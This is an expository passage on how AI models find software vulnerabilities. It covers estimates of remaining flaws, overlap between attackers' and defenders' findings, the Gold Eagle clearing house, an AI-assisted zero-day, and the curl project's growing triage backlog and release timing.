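The main objection to the claim that the supply of flaws will run out is that each better model or harness finds flaws the last one missed. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* compares AI discovery to the early days of fuzzing, when a new tool also exposed a backlog of flaws. Firefox had been through decades of fuzzing and expert review by 2026, yet models still found hundreds of flaws in it, including one that was 20 years old.

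More recently, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). This is what we would expect if the objection were right, but it isn't a clean test because some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla added after April or in files it had not yet searched.

### Why falling counts do not prove exhaustion

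Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that a certain model can reach, meaning that it has some chance of finding them. Each pass over the code finds 40% of the reachable flaws that remain, and developers fix them all before the next pass. The first pass finds 400 and leaves 600. The next finds 240 and leaves 360, and the one after that finds 144 and leaves 216. In general, pass number *n* finds

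1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6^(*n* − 1)

flaws. Each count is 40% lower than the one before, so an observer could correctly work out that 216 reachable flaws remain.

Suppose a better model can find 3,000 flaws in the same program, including the original 1,000. Developers have already fixed 784, which leaves 2,216. If the new model also finds 40% of the remaining flaws in each pass, its first pass finds about 886, more than twice as many as the old model's first pass. The earlier decline showed only that the old model was running out of flaws it could find.

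The number of flaws found in Firefox rose from 22 to 271, which resembles this example. But Mozilla had also built its own harness in the meantime, so the two numbers don't show how much of the rise came from the model.

Even with a single model, falling counts can be misleading because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 flaws are easy, and each pass finds 70% of those that remain. The other 500 are hard, and each pass finds only 10% of those that remain. The first pass again finds 400, but the next two find 150 and 72. After three passes, 378 flaws are left, nearly all of them hard. An observer who extrapolated from the drop from 400 to 150 would expect a total of 640 flaws, with only 18 left.

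A falling count still helps defenders against attackers with similar tools. After three passes in the first example, an attacker who runs the old model once would find about 86 flaws instead of 400. But that protection is much weaker against an attacker who gets the better model before the defenders have used it.

### Estimating the stock from two scans

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If half of the marked fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish. Comparing two scans of the same code can give a similar estimate of how many flaws it contains, known and unknown.

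Suppose one model finds 300 flaws, another finds 600, and 150 are on both lists. The second model found half of the first model's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 600 suggest a total of 1,200. As a formula,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 300 × 600 / 150 = 1,200

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws in the two scans and *m* is the number in common. Together the models found 750 different flaws, so about 450 remain unknown.

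The estimate assumes that a flaw's chance of being on one list is unrelated to its chance of being on the other. Both models must also scan the same version of the code, and someone must recognize when two reports describe the same flaw. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

| Situation | Flaws recorded on both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 150 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
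| Both models tend to find the same easy flaws | 250 | 720 | 1,200 |
| The models concentrate on different files | 50 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Triage fails to match 50 of the shared flaws | 100 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| The code has 1,800 more flaws that neither model can find | 150 | 1,200 | 3,000 |

Models trained on similar data are likely to find the same easy flaws, which makes the number of remaining flaws look smaller than it is. The last row shows a more basic problem, because the two lists are the same whether or not the extra 1,800 flaws exist. The method can therefore estimate only how many flaws current tools can find.

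The formula doesn't work for the Firefox counts because Mozilla fixes the flaws from one search before a newer model starts the next, so almost no flaw can be found twice. For Linux, the estimate depends on how many flaws both searches found, which is unknown. It would be 1,000 if the Arizona team's 1,000 flaws included all 479 that Mythos found, and about 2,000 if they included only half of those. A better test would run two unrelated models on the same unpatched copy of the kernel, searching every file equally thoroughly.

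### New flaws from new code

The examples so far have assumed that nobody adds flaws between passes. Suppose instead that developers add 100 reachable flaws before each pass, and that each pass finds 40% of the flaws present. The number present before each pass eventually settles at 250, of which the model finds 100 and leaves 150. A better model that finds 80% would also settle at finding 100 per pass, but would leave only 25. Once the number found per pass has settled, it therefore shows how fast developers add flaws, not how many remain.

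The Linux kernel's steady count of about 500 CVEs per release may have reflected this kind of balance between new flaws and what the tools of the time could find. The count doubled and then tripled as AI tools improved, so the steady count clearly didn't mean the kernel was almost free of flaws.

Developers can reduce the inflow by searching new code before they release it. If they catch 80 of every 100 new flaws this way, the model that finds 40% per pass eventually leaves 30 flaws instead of 150. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as it enters the code, and Aas recommends the same for all software. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, who wrote WeLiveSecurity's account, thinks this could eventually make software virtually flaw-free, though he admits he may be too optimistic.

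Aas is less hopeful because any change, even a fix, can add a flaw. If one fix in twenty did, April's 423 fixes in Firefox would have added about 21 flaws, almost as many as Mozilla fixed in a typical month of 2025.

AI-written code could increase the supply of new flaws. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, chosen because a careless solution would contain a well-known type of flaw. About 45% of the solutions contained one. That figure doesn't give the rate for ordinary code, where fewer tasks invite such mistakes, and the test included no human programmers for comparison. The models are also old now. But even if newer models make fewer mistakes, the total number of flaws also depends on how much code is written. A team that produces three times as much code with half as many flaws per line adds 50% more flaws than before.

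Reviewing that code with AI will help less if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the writer, as Pahwa and colleagues argued models from the same family do. In a footnote to its claim that flaws are finite, Mozilla warns that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding flaws may grow at least as fast as search tools improve. Mozilla's engineers therefore want people to remain able to understand critical software such as browsers and operating systems.

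## When both sides search the same code

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, but attackers might never have found most of them. A fix protects users only if it removes a flaw that attackers have found or would have found. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defenders who search harder barely reduce the number that attackers can use.

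That conclusion doesn't follow if defenders find many more flaws than attackers do. Suppose defenders find and fix 300 flaws in a program, attackers find 30, and 24 are on both lists. Only 8% of the defenders' fixes removed a flaw that attackers had found, but those fixes removed 80% of the flaws on the attackers' list. "Overlap" can mean either percentage. The 80% measures how well the search protected users, and the 8% measures how much of the work was necessary, although the defenders couldn't have known in advance which 24 flaws mattered.

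### How more searching changes the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled what happens when both sides search more. They count the zero-days that an attacker acquires over some period. If a program contains *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, the expected number is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

where neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*. The fraction (*N* − *D*) / *N* is the share of flaws that the defender has missed.

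The formula depends on three simplifying assumptions: the attacker's finds are unrelated to the defender's, nobody adds new flaws during the period, and each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left. The model also stops counting a flaw as a zero-day as soon as the defender finds it, so it leaves out the time it takes to write and install a fix.

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and each side has a probability *p* of finding any given flaw, independently of the other side. On average, the attacker finds 100*p* flaws and the defender misses a share 1 − *p* of those, which leaves the attacker with 100*p*(1 − *p*) unrepaired flaws.

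| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can still use | Chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. The number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds half of the total. Beyond that point, more searching by both sides removes more usable flaws than it adds. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Attackers can go around a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value.

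But an attacker may need only one usable flaw. At *p* = 0.99, the average number of usable flaws has fallen to about one, yet the attacker still has a 63% chance of holding at least one. To reduce that chance to 10%, both sides would have to find 99.9% of the flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider how many flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero-day. In the program with 100 flaws, the attacker must find 2 if the defender has found 50, 10 if the defender has found 90, and all 100 if the defender has found 99. The attacker therefore needs to find far fewer flaws than the defender until the defender has found nearly all of them.

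Unequal effort changes the peak number of usable flaws that attackers hold. The peak is 50 if attackers always find twice as many flaws as defenders, and 12.5 if they always find half as many. In both cases, it comes when defenders have found half of the flaws.

Nobody knows where real programs are on this curve, because nobody knows how many flaws they contain. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a near-term advantage for attackers, followed by a period in which defense can scale up more effectively. This forecast matches the shape of the curve, but it doesn't measure where programs are on it. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the later period comes only if defenders find flaws faster than developers add them.

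### What similar tools change

If attackers and defenders use the same AI model, the flaws they find are correlated. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that the flaws found by highly optimized tools might overlap more than those found by people, and they calculated that this overlap would help defenders. Because it could even offset attackers' early gains from searching more, they considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

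Let *c* be the chance that the defender also finds a flaw that the attacker has found. The attacker then has 100*p*(1 − *c*) usable flaws. If the two sides find flaws independently, *c* equals *p*.

Suppose each side finds only 10 of the 100 flaws. If their discoveries are unrelated, the attacker can use 9 of its 10. If *c* is 0.6, the attacker can use 4, and if *c* is 0.9, only 1. This overlap protects the defender even though about 90 flaws remain in the program, because the attacker hasn't found most of them.

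Attackers can weaken this protection by getting a better model or by searching differently. If each side finds 50 flaws but the two sides focus on different files, *c* might fall to 0.3. The attacker would then have 35 usable flaws, compared with 25 if the two sides' discoveries were unrelated.

### Overlap before language models

Researchers first measured overlap to help governments decide whether to keep flaws secret. If other people are unlikely to find a flaw, keeping it secret puts fewer people at risk.

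In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, which came from a group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the underlying flaws became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the two sides found few of the same flaws because people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who publish what they find.

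These figures include only flaws that somebody else disclosed. If a spy agency found one of the group's flaws and kept it secret, it would not count as an overlap. The percentages are therefore minimums, and we can learn little from them about how often two attackers hold the same flaw.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and found that at least two independent parties had discovered 12.7% of them. It gives rates of 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. Fixes may partly explain this, since nobody needs to report a flaw that its maker has already removed.

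Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock of exploits with public disclosures, while Herr and colleagues mostly compared defenders with other defenders. As evidence of overlap with a government's own stock, Herr and colleagues cite a leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency. Somebody else had already used one of five serious flaws in the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. That gives an overlap rate of 20%, but they warn against relying on it because nobody knows how much of the agency's stock leaked.

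Duplicates are also easy to miscount. In July 2017, Herr and colleagues reported that independent parties found 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) explain that they had trusted the labels in Chrome's bug database. Google's automated testing system had generated many of the duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. Herr and Schneier then checked the records by hand and counted only flaws that two different parties had submitted. AI-generated bug reports could cause the same mistake, because one person who runs a model ten times can easily report the same flaw ten times.

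### Overlap between language models

In 2026, researchers began to measure overlap by giving several models the same code. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and supporting software on a program that companies use to connect to language models. Nobody had published the program's flaws, so the models could not have memorized them. Each combination examined about 150 files twice. The researchers merged reports with the same cause and confirmed 265 security flaws.

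The best combination found 160 of the 265 flaws (60.4%), so a defender who used it alone would have missed 105 that other combinations found. Only 38 of the flaws were found by just one model, and the other 227 were found by at least two.

Even two runs of the same model don't find all the same flaws. The flaws that both runs found made up 35% to 83% of all those that either found, depending on the model. If each run found 100 flaws, the two would share about 52 at the low end and 91 at the high end. An attacker who ran the defender's model once would therefore find about 9 to 48 flaws that the defender's single run had missed.

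In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheaper models could find flaws that AI had already found. They took 95 published flaws that an analyzer from their company, AISLE, had discovered in eight open-source projects. Ten inexpensive models, half of them open-weight (free for anyone to download and run), searched the old code four times each. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, the worst found 38, and the ten together found 85.

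Searching with several models worked slightly better than repeating one. One pass by each of the top four models found an expected 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four passes by the best model. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70, at about half the cost of the best model's four passes.

The overlap also depended on the programming language. When the models first received a short briefing on each program, all ten found the same 21 flaws, 18 of them in JavaScript or PHP, two languages common in web applications. No model found 11 other flaws, nine of them in C, an older language that many basic internet programs use. The typical model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws but only 31% of the C flaws. Defenders should therefore expect attackers to find many of the same web flaws soon, even with cheap tools.

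This test probably overstates how often an attacker would find the same flaws, because Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, while an attacker has to choose among thousands. All 95 flaws were also public, and Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that models can recall published flaws from their training data. The same problem affects *QuiLL* (2025), which found strong overlap in the known flaws that older models recognized.

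A count of duplicate AI reports from real projects is still missing. It would show how often people who choose their own models, files and instructions find the same flaws, but like the older studies, it would cover only people who report what they find.

### The value of searching first

The formula 100*p*(1 − *c*) gives the number of usable flaws after both sides have finished searching. Until then, the side that starts earlier has an advantage. Suppose each side eventually finds 50 of 100 flaws, and defenders install a fix as soon as they find a flaw. The table shows how many flaws attackers can use.

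| Chance that defenders find a flaw that attackers find | Attackers search first | Defenders search first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated finds) | 50, falling to 25 once defenders have searched | Never more than 25 |
| 80% (similar tools) | 50, falling to 10 | Never more than 10 |
| 100% (identical finds) | 50, falling to 0 | 0 |

A head start helps defenders more when the two sides' tools are more alike. When their finds are unrelated, it keeps attackers from getting 25 flaws they would otherwise have used for a while, compared with all 50 when the finds are identical. In practice defenders also need time to write fixes and get people to install them, so a head start has to be longer than the search itself.

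Developers of the strongest models can create such a head start by giving defenders access before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which allowed Mozilla to repair the 271 flaws before attackers could use the same model on Firefox. The executive order behind the US government's program for sharing flaws also encourages developers to give the government early access to their models, according to Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026).

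The advantage lasts until attackers get a comparable model from somewhere else. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will develop similar capabilities in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. Criminals, who lack a government's resources, may have to wait for an open-weight model, which no developer can withdraw once people have downloaded it. No one seems to have directly measured how far open-weight models lag behind in finding flaws.

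Cheaper models already find enough flaws to limit what restricting access to frontier models can achieve. In the test by Galea Curmi and Wilde, strong low-cost models found about as many flaws as the frontier models at roughly a tenth of the cost, though the frontier models raised fewer false alarms. In the test by Simecek and colleagues, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62 of AISLE's 95 flaws. Neither result shows what an attacker would lose by not having Mythos Preview, because Simecek and colleagues did not have frontier models search for flaws, and Galea Curmi and Wilde tested models on only one program.

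Attackers can also get more from a weaker model by improving its harness. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal instruction with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's functions call each other. With the detailed instruction, scores based on the number and severity of the flaws found rose by 86% for a small open-weight model and 36% for a medium-sized one, but only 2% for a frontier model. The instruction's detail and the map changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to the map alone. Restricting the best model would not stop attackers from improving weaker ones in this way.

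### Gold Eagle and the sharing of finds

Defenders can also search more efficiently by sharing what they find. Suppose ten organizations use the same program, and each finds a random 10 of its 100 flaws. Because of duplicates, their 100 finds include only about 65 different flaws. If they share these, each organization can protect itself against all 65 instead of only the 10 it found. If they also divide up the code so that nobody searches the same part twice, the same effort could find up to 100.

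On July 14, 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a federal clearing house that collects reports of security flaws from many organizations and coordinates their repair. It carries out Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Providers of open-source software also take part. One of its stated aims, according to Inside Privacy, is to "reduce duplicative scanning efforts."

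Reducing duplication would help most if defenders all use similar models, because ten organizations running the same model might find nearly the same ten flaws. But maintainers can also use duplicates to decide what to repair first, because attackers with similar tools will probably find the same flaws that several defenders found independently. Gold Eagle could supply the missing count of duplicate AI reports if it records who found each flaw and with which model.

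The clearing house was already operating when the White House announced it, but its value depends on how much companies contribute. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* warns that industry has to trust the system enough to share the flaws it finds. A company that reports an unrepaired flaw risks somebody leaking or using it. Some companies may also hesitate because the executive order required the Treasury to consult the National Security Agency in setting up the clearing house, and that agency has kept flaws secret for its own use and then lost control of them.

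*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes other federal, state and private programs that had begun by September and that companies can use instead. Several programs reach more companies than a single program would, but they could repeat each other's searches unless they exchange results.

### Who is left out

The main objection to restricted access is that it leaves defenders without access exposed. When chosen organizations search their own software first, attackers can turn to programs that nobody with access has examined. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* points out that the clearing house is not open to the public and that it is unclear who will be able to use it.

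In the model, if the defender finds no flaws, the attacker keeps every flaw it finds. More searching by attackers then always makes things worse, with no later benefit to defenders. The trailing-edge organizations that Murphy and Stone describe, which invest little in security, are in a similar position.

These companies get some protection from other people's work. A small business that uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's search for flaws without needing its own AI model, as long as it installs the update. But Murphy and Stone note that customers of large technology companies also run a lot of software they wrote themselves, and no outside maker will send them fixes for it.

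Opening the best model to everyone would help defenders who now lack access and have the staff to use it. But attackers would get the model at the same time, and companies that barely invest in security would gain little. A compromise is for organizations with early access to search widely used open-source programs for vulnerabilities and send fixes to the maintainers. This could protect many people who have no access, though it wouldn't fix vulnerabilities in companies' own code.

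Even when everyone has access to the most capable models, the cost of running them leaves some code exposed. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) lists this growing cost among the reasons that AI may favor attackers. Defenders have to search everything they use, while attackers can concentrate on one part of it. Suppose a defender uses ten programs with 100 flaws each, and each side can afford to find 50 flaws. If the defender finds 5 in each program and the attacker finds 50 in one, the attacker can expect 47.5 of them to be usable, compared with 25 if both sides had searched the same single program. To bring the number back to 25, the defender would have to find 500 flaws. Attackers who need to break into one particular system have less freedom to choose, so this advantage is greatest for criminals who will take any victim.

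### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

The AI-assisted zero-day exploit that Google described in May 2026 came from criminals of this kind. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that a well-known group planned to use it against many victims for money. The exploit, written in Python, let attackers bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based administration tool. Google warned the tool's maker, which patched the flaw. Google believes its discovery may have prevented the attack.

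Google inferred that AI was involved from the exploit's code, which contained unusually detailed comments and explanatory text, along with a made-up severity score that looked official. Google is confident the attackers used neither its own Gemini models nor Claude Mythos, but it has not identified the model they used. If Google is right, restricting access to Mythos did not prevent this exploit. Code that a person had cleaned up might not contain such signs, so similar exploits could easily go unnoticed. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, thinks several others are probably in use.

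Google had not determined whether AI also found the flaw. If it did, defenders with the same model might have found the flaw first by searching the tool's code. If a person found it and AI only wrote the exploit, the case shows that AI can help attackers use a flaw, but not whether AI searches by attackers and defenders find the same flaws. The case also does not show that defenders' searches catch what attackers find, because Google has not explained how it discovered the exploit.

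A researcher could learn more by running the models available in early 2026 on the unpatched version of the tool, without telling them where to look. If most runs found the flaw, the attackers' model could plausibly have found it too, and a defender's search would probably have caught it. Google has not named the tool, so outsiders cannot run this test.

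## From a reported flaw to a released fix

Google's warning in May let a software maker patch one flaw before a mass attack. Many maintainers now receive reports every day, and they have to triage each one, check that it isn't a duplicate, and write, test and release a fix before the report helps any user. AI has sped up some of these steps far more than others.

The best-documented example is curl, a free program and library that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. He writes openly about nearly every flaw that people report in it.

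### What a report costs to handle

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project handled reported flaws. Reports came in privately through HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws, and one of the seven people on curl's security team usually answered within an hour. The team then worked out whether the claim was true and whether it mattered for security, which usually involved several people and took anywhere from hours to several days. If the flaw was real, the team agreed on its severity with the reporter and drafted a patch. Someone also had to work out when the flaw had entered the code and write a public advisory. Except for serious flaws, the details normally came out with the next release.

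AI has helped reporters most. They used to struggle to build a reproducer, a test that triggers the problem, but now need only a prompt or two, according to the blog archive *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. A good reproducer also helps curl's maintainers by showing that something really goes wrong. But AI, like many human reporters, is still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, so the maintainers have to make that judgment.

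In his October 6 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, writing the fix is usually quick.

The talk also quotes an estimate from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Triaging them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, but it is low by curl's standards.

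### How curl's reports changed

curl used to pay for reports of real flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. During 2025 the bounty attracted more and more "AI slop", meaning confident reports of flaws that did not exist. One example in the talk described a function that curl does not have and a crash that never happened. The team still had to check such claims, so curl ended the bounty on February 1, 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site where it develops its code.

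The number of reports fell at first, though Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, one of his weekly emails, thought it was too early to draw conclusions. In March curl went back to HackerOne because GitHub had not worked well enough for handling reports. Reports then came in faster than ever, but most were accurate.

Ending the bounty probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, lists 27 other projects whose developers told him they had seen the same trend, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. Those projects didn't all change their rules when curl did, but better models were available to everyone.

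In September 2025 curl was getting three or four reports a week. By April 2026 it was getting about eight a week, or one every 20 hours, according to *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. In late May the average was more than one a day, which *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) puts at four to five times the 2024 rate. About ten arrived each day for several days in October, and *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* describes a week spent mostly on sorting, fixing and dismissing them. The rate then fell, and *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* mentions eight new reports that week, none of which turned out to be a vulnerability.

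In April the team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same as in 2024, before the slop reports began. If triage takes four hours per report, each confirmed vulnerability takes around 26 hours of triage. Some of the other reports are still useful, because about 43% of those that arrived in 2026 before November described real bugs that didn't affect security.

In May, the project expected to publish 55 CVEs in 2026, according to *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*. By November, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities.

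Several people run the same tools on the same code and report the same flaws, which adds to the load. These duplicates are tedious to spot when each report is hundreds of lines long and repetitive. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the curl project therefore asks people to explain problems briefly and in their own words.

Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the Linux desktop GNOME, argues in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026) that demanding rewritten reports would backfire, because someone with 100 findings won't spend months rewriting them and may publish them elsewhere or stop looking. He too finds that most AI reports are now fairly good, though they often exaggerate severity and sometimes include invented data. The disagreement is partly about whether maintainers' or reporters' time is scarcer. A short human summary at the top of an AI report, which Stenberg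 also recommends, would save maintainers much of the reading without making reporters rewrite everything.

### Are the new findings less serious?

Stenberg said in his talk that new findings tend to be less serious, and several batches of AI findings in curl support this. *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* covers a large early batch from the companies ZeroPath and AISLE. In May 2026 someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl for Stenberg, and in June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in cooperation with OpenAI (*[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*). The latest triaged batch came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) describes an automated email on November 5 that announced 45 vulnerabilities at once.

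| Batch | Findings | What curl's team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and AISLE, 2025 | 809 possible issues | About 15% were real problems of some kind |
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 vulnerability; the rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms |
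| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 non-bugs, 1 finding that was completely wrong |

All five vulnerabilities in the last batch were low severity. Many recent findings involve combinations of options that no real program is likely to use, and Stenberg thinks treating them as security problems does little to help users. But the curl project can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because if it refuses to give one a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and another organization can assign the number.

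The trend may be partly specific to curl. AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl before the Mythos scan, so the easier flaws were mostly gone. The project has also raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so it now classes some findings as ordinary bugs. In Firefox, by contrast, the share of high-severity flaws was about the same in October as in April.

Most AI reports are trivial, but on September 15 Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS Scanner, reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. The attack requires so many conditions that a crash is far more likely than code execution, yet the curl project rated the flaw high, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. A maintainer who skipped AI reports because most are trivial would have missed it.

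### How well AI writes fixes

The best-known test of automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, fully automated systems searched real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together, the seven finalists found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, so a single system could have done no better and probably did worse. Today's models are also much better than those of 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

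A contest with planted flaws also leaves out the step that takes curl's team longest, which is deciding whether each reported flaw is real and worth fixing. The organizers already knew that the flaws they had planted were real and worth fixing.

Evidence from real projects is more mixed. Several of the 45 findings from OSS Scanner came with patches. Some were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. One patch would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability the report described. One bad patch in a single batch is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate, but it shows why curl's maintainers still review every change themselves. Nearly two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs in the batch were still unfixed.

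Catanzaro reports that people who send vulnerability reports to GNOME rarely attach a fix, and that reviewing a fix adds work for volunteers who already have too much. Code contributions written with AI have risen steeply at curl. Stenberg suspects that some of the contributors don't understand their own changes, and curl now limits each person to two open proposals at a time.

A patch can also be correct but incomplete. CSET's warning about patching the exploit instead of the flaw applies to people as well as models, and AI has made such mistakes easier to spot. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, many researchers feed them to their models and look for omissions or similar mistakes nearby. This eventually improves the code, but one fix can lead to several new reports.

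### How a backlog grows

Suppose a project receives 30 valid reports a week and has the staff to deal with 20. The backlog grows by 10 a week, so after 26 weeks 260 reports are waiting. If the team takes them in order, a new report waits 260/20 = 13 weeks before anyone deals with it. With *a* reports arriving each week and a capacity of *c*, the wait after *t* weeks is

(*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c*

as long as *a* is larger than *c*.

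If the team hires enough people to handle 30 reports a week, the queue stops growing but still holds 260 reports, so a new report still waits almost nine weeks. If the team can handle 40 a week, it clears the backlog in 26 weeks.

Whether AI can supply the extra capacity depends on which step it speeds up. Suppose each report takes ten hours, eight for triage and two for the fix. Halving the time for the fix raises capacity from 20 reports a week to about 22, which is not enough to shrink the backlog. Halving the time for triage raises it to about 33, and the backlog starts to shrink. At curl, where triage takes most of the time, better automatic patches would help less than a model that could reliably tell vulnerabilities from other bugs.

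The team doesn't have to take reports in order. curl's maintainers can quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity and deal with the rest at once. They confirmed September's serious flaw within hours. In the example, the 13-week wait would then mostly affect minor flaws, provided someone takes a first look at every report when it arrives.

Reports also come in bursts. If 70 arrive in one week and 8 in each week after that, a team that can handle 20 a week needs about four more weeks to clear the 50 left over from the first, or longer if another large batch arrives in the meantime. *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* mentions 25 more findings from OSS Scanner, all low-severity, which the team put off until after the release planned for the following Wednesday.

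The team had tried a more drastic remedy in July, when it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg said this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and worked on neglected parts of curl, and no emergency came up. But a pause does not fix flaws, and attackers could keep searching for them. When the pause ended, Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from it, though he said he would be surprised if they had.

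### Faster releases

A finished fix still has to wait for a release. The serious flaw in curl was reported on September 15. The team confirmed it on the first day and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six because of it, but the fix still wasn't released until October 14, 29 days after the report. Stenberg says the team waited because it wanted to avoid new mistakes and include other fixes.

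If developers finish fixes at random times, the average fix waits half a cycle for its release: four weeks with an eight-week cycle, three with a six-week cycle and one with a two-week cycle. But every release takes work, however few fixes it contains. The October release came with 24 CVEs, and because curl also maintains three older versions, the team had to adapt fixes for those, 55 patches in all (*[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*).

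Companies with more staff have shortened their cycles further. Canonical, which makes the Linux system Ubuntu, is moving to a two-week cycle for its kernels, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). It also aims to give users a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure, so they have some protection until the patch is ready. Google has also sped up Chrome's releases. At Mozilla, more than a hundred people contributed code to the Firefox effort, writing and reviewing patches, while others handled triage, tested the fixes and managed their release. Mozilla had to build this part of its system specifically for Firefox, but other projects may be able to reuse the harness that finds the flaws.

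Microsoft releases most of its fixes once a month. Stenberg's talk lists 167 in one release in the spring of 2026, close to the record. These totals often differ between sources, because some include flaws in code that the Edge browser shares with Chrome, or fixes that came out earlier in the month. Small differences between months therefore mean little. Even a large rise in fixes doesn't show whether Microsoft's backlog is shrinking, because nobody outside the company knows how many reports are waiting.

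curl can't hire its way out, so it has opened up the process instead. Since October 26 it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help to assess them or write a fix. Volunteers have responded, and by late November more than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record. The price is that attackers can read the same reports. A fix may be visible in curl's public code for several weeks before the release that contains it, and Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaw.

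## After a fix is published: exploit writing against installation

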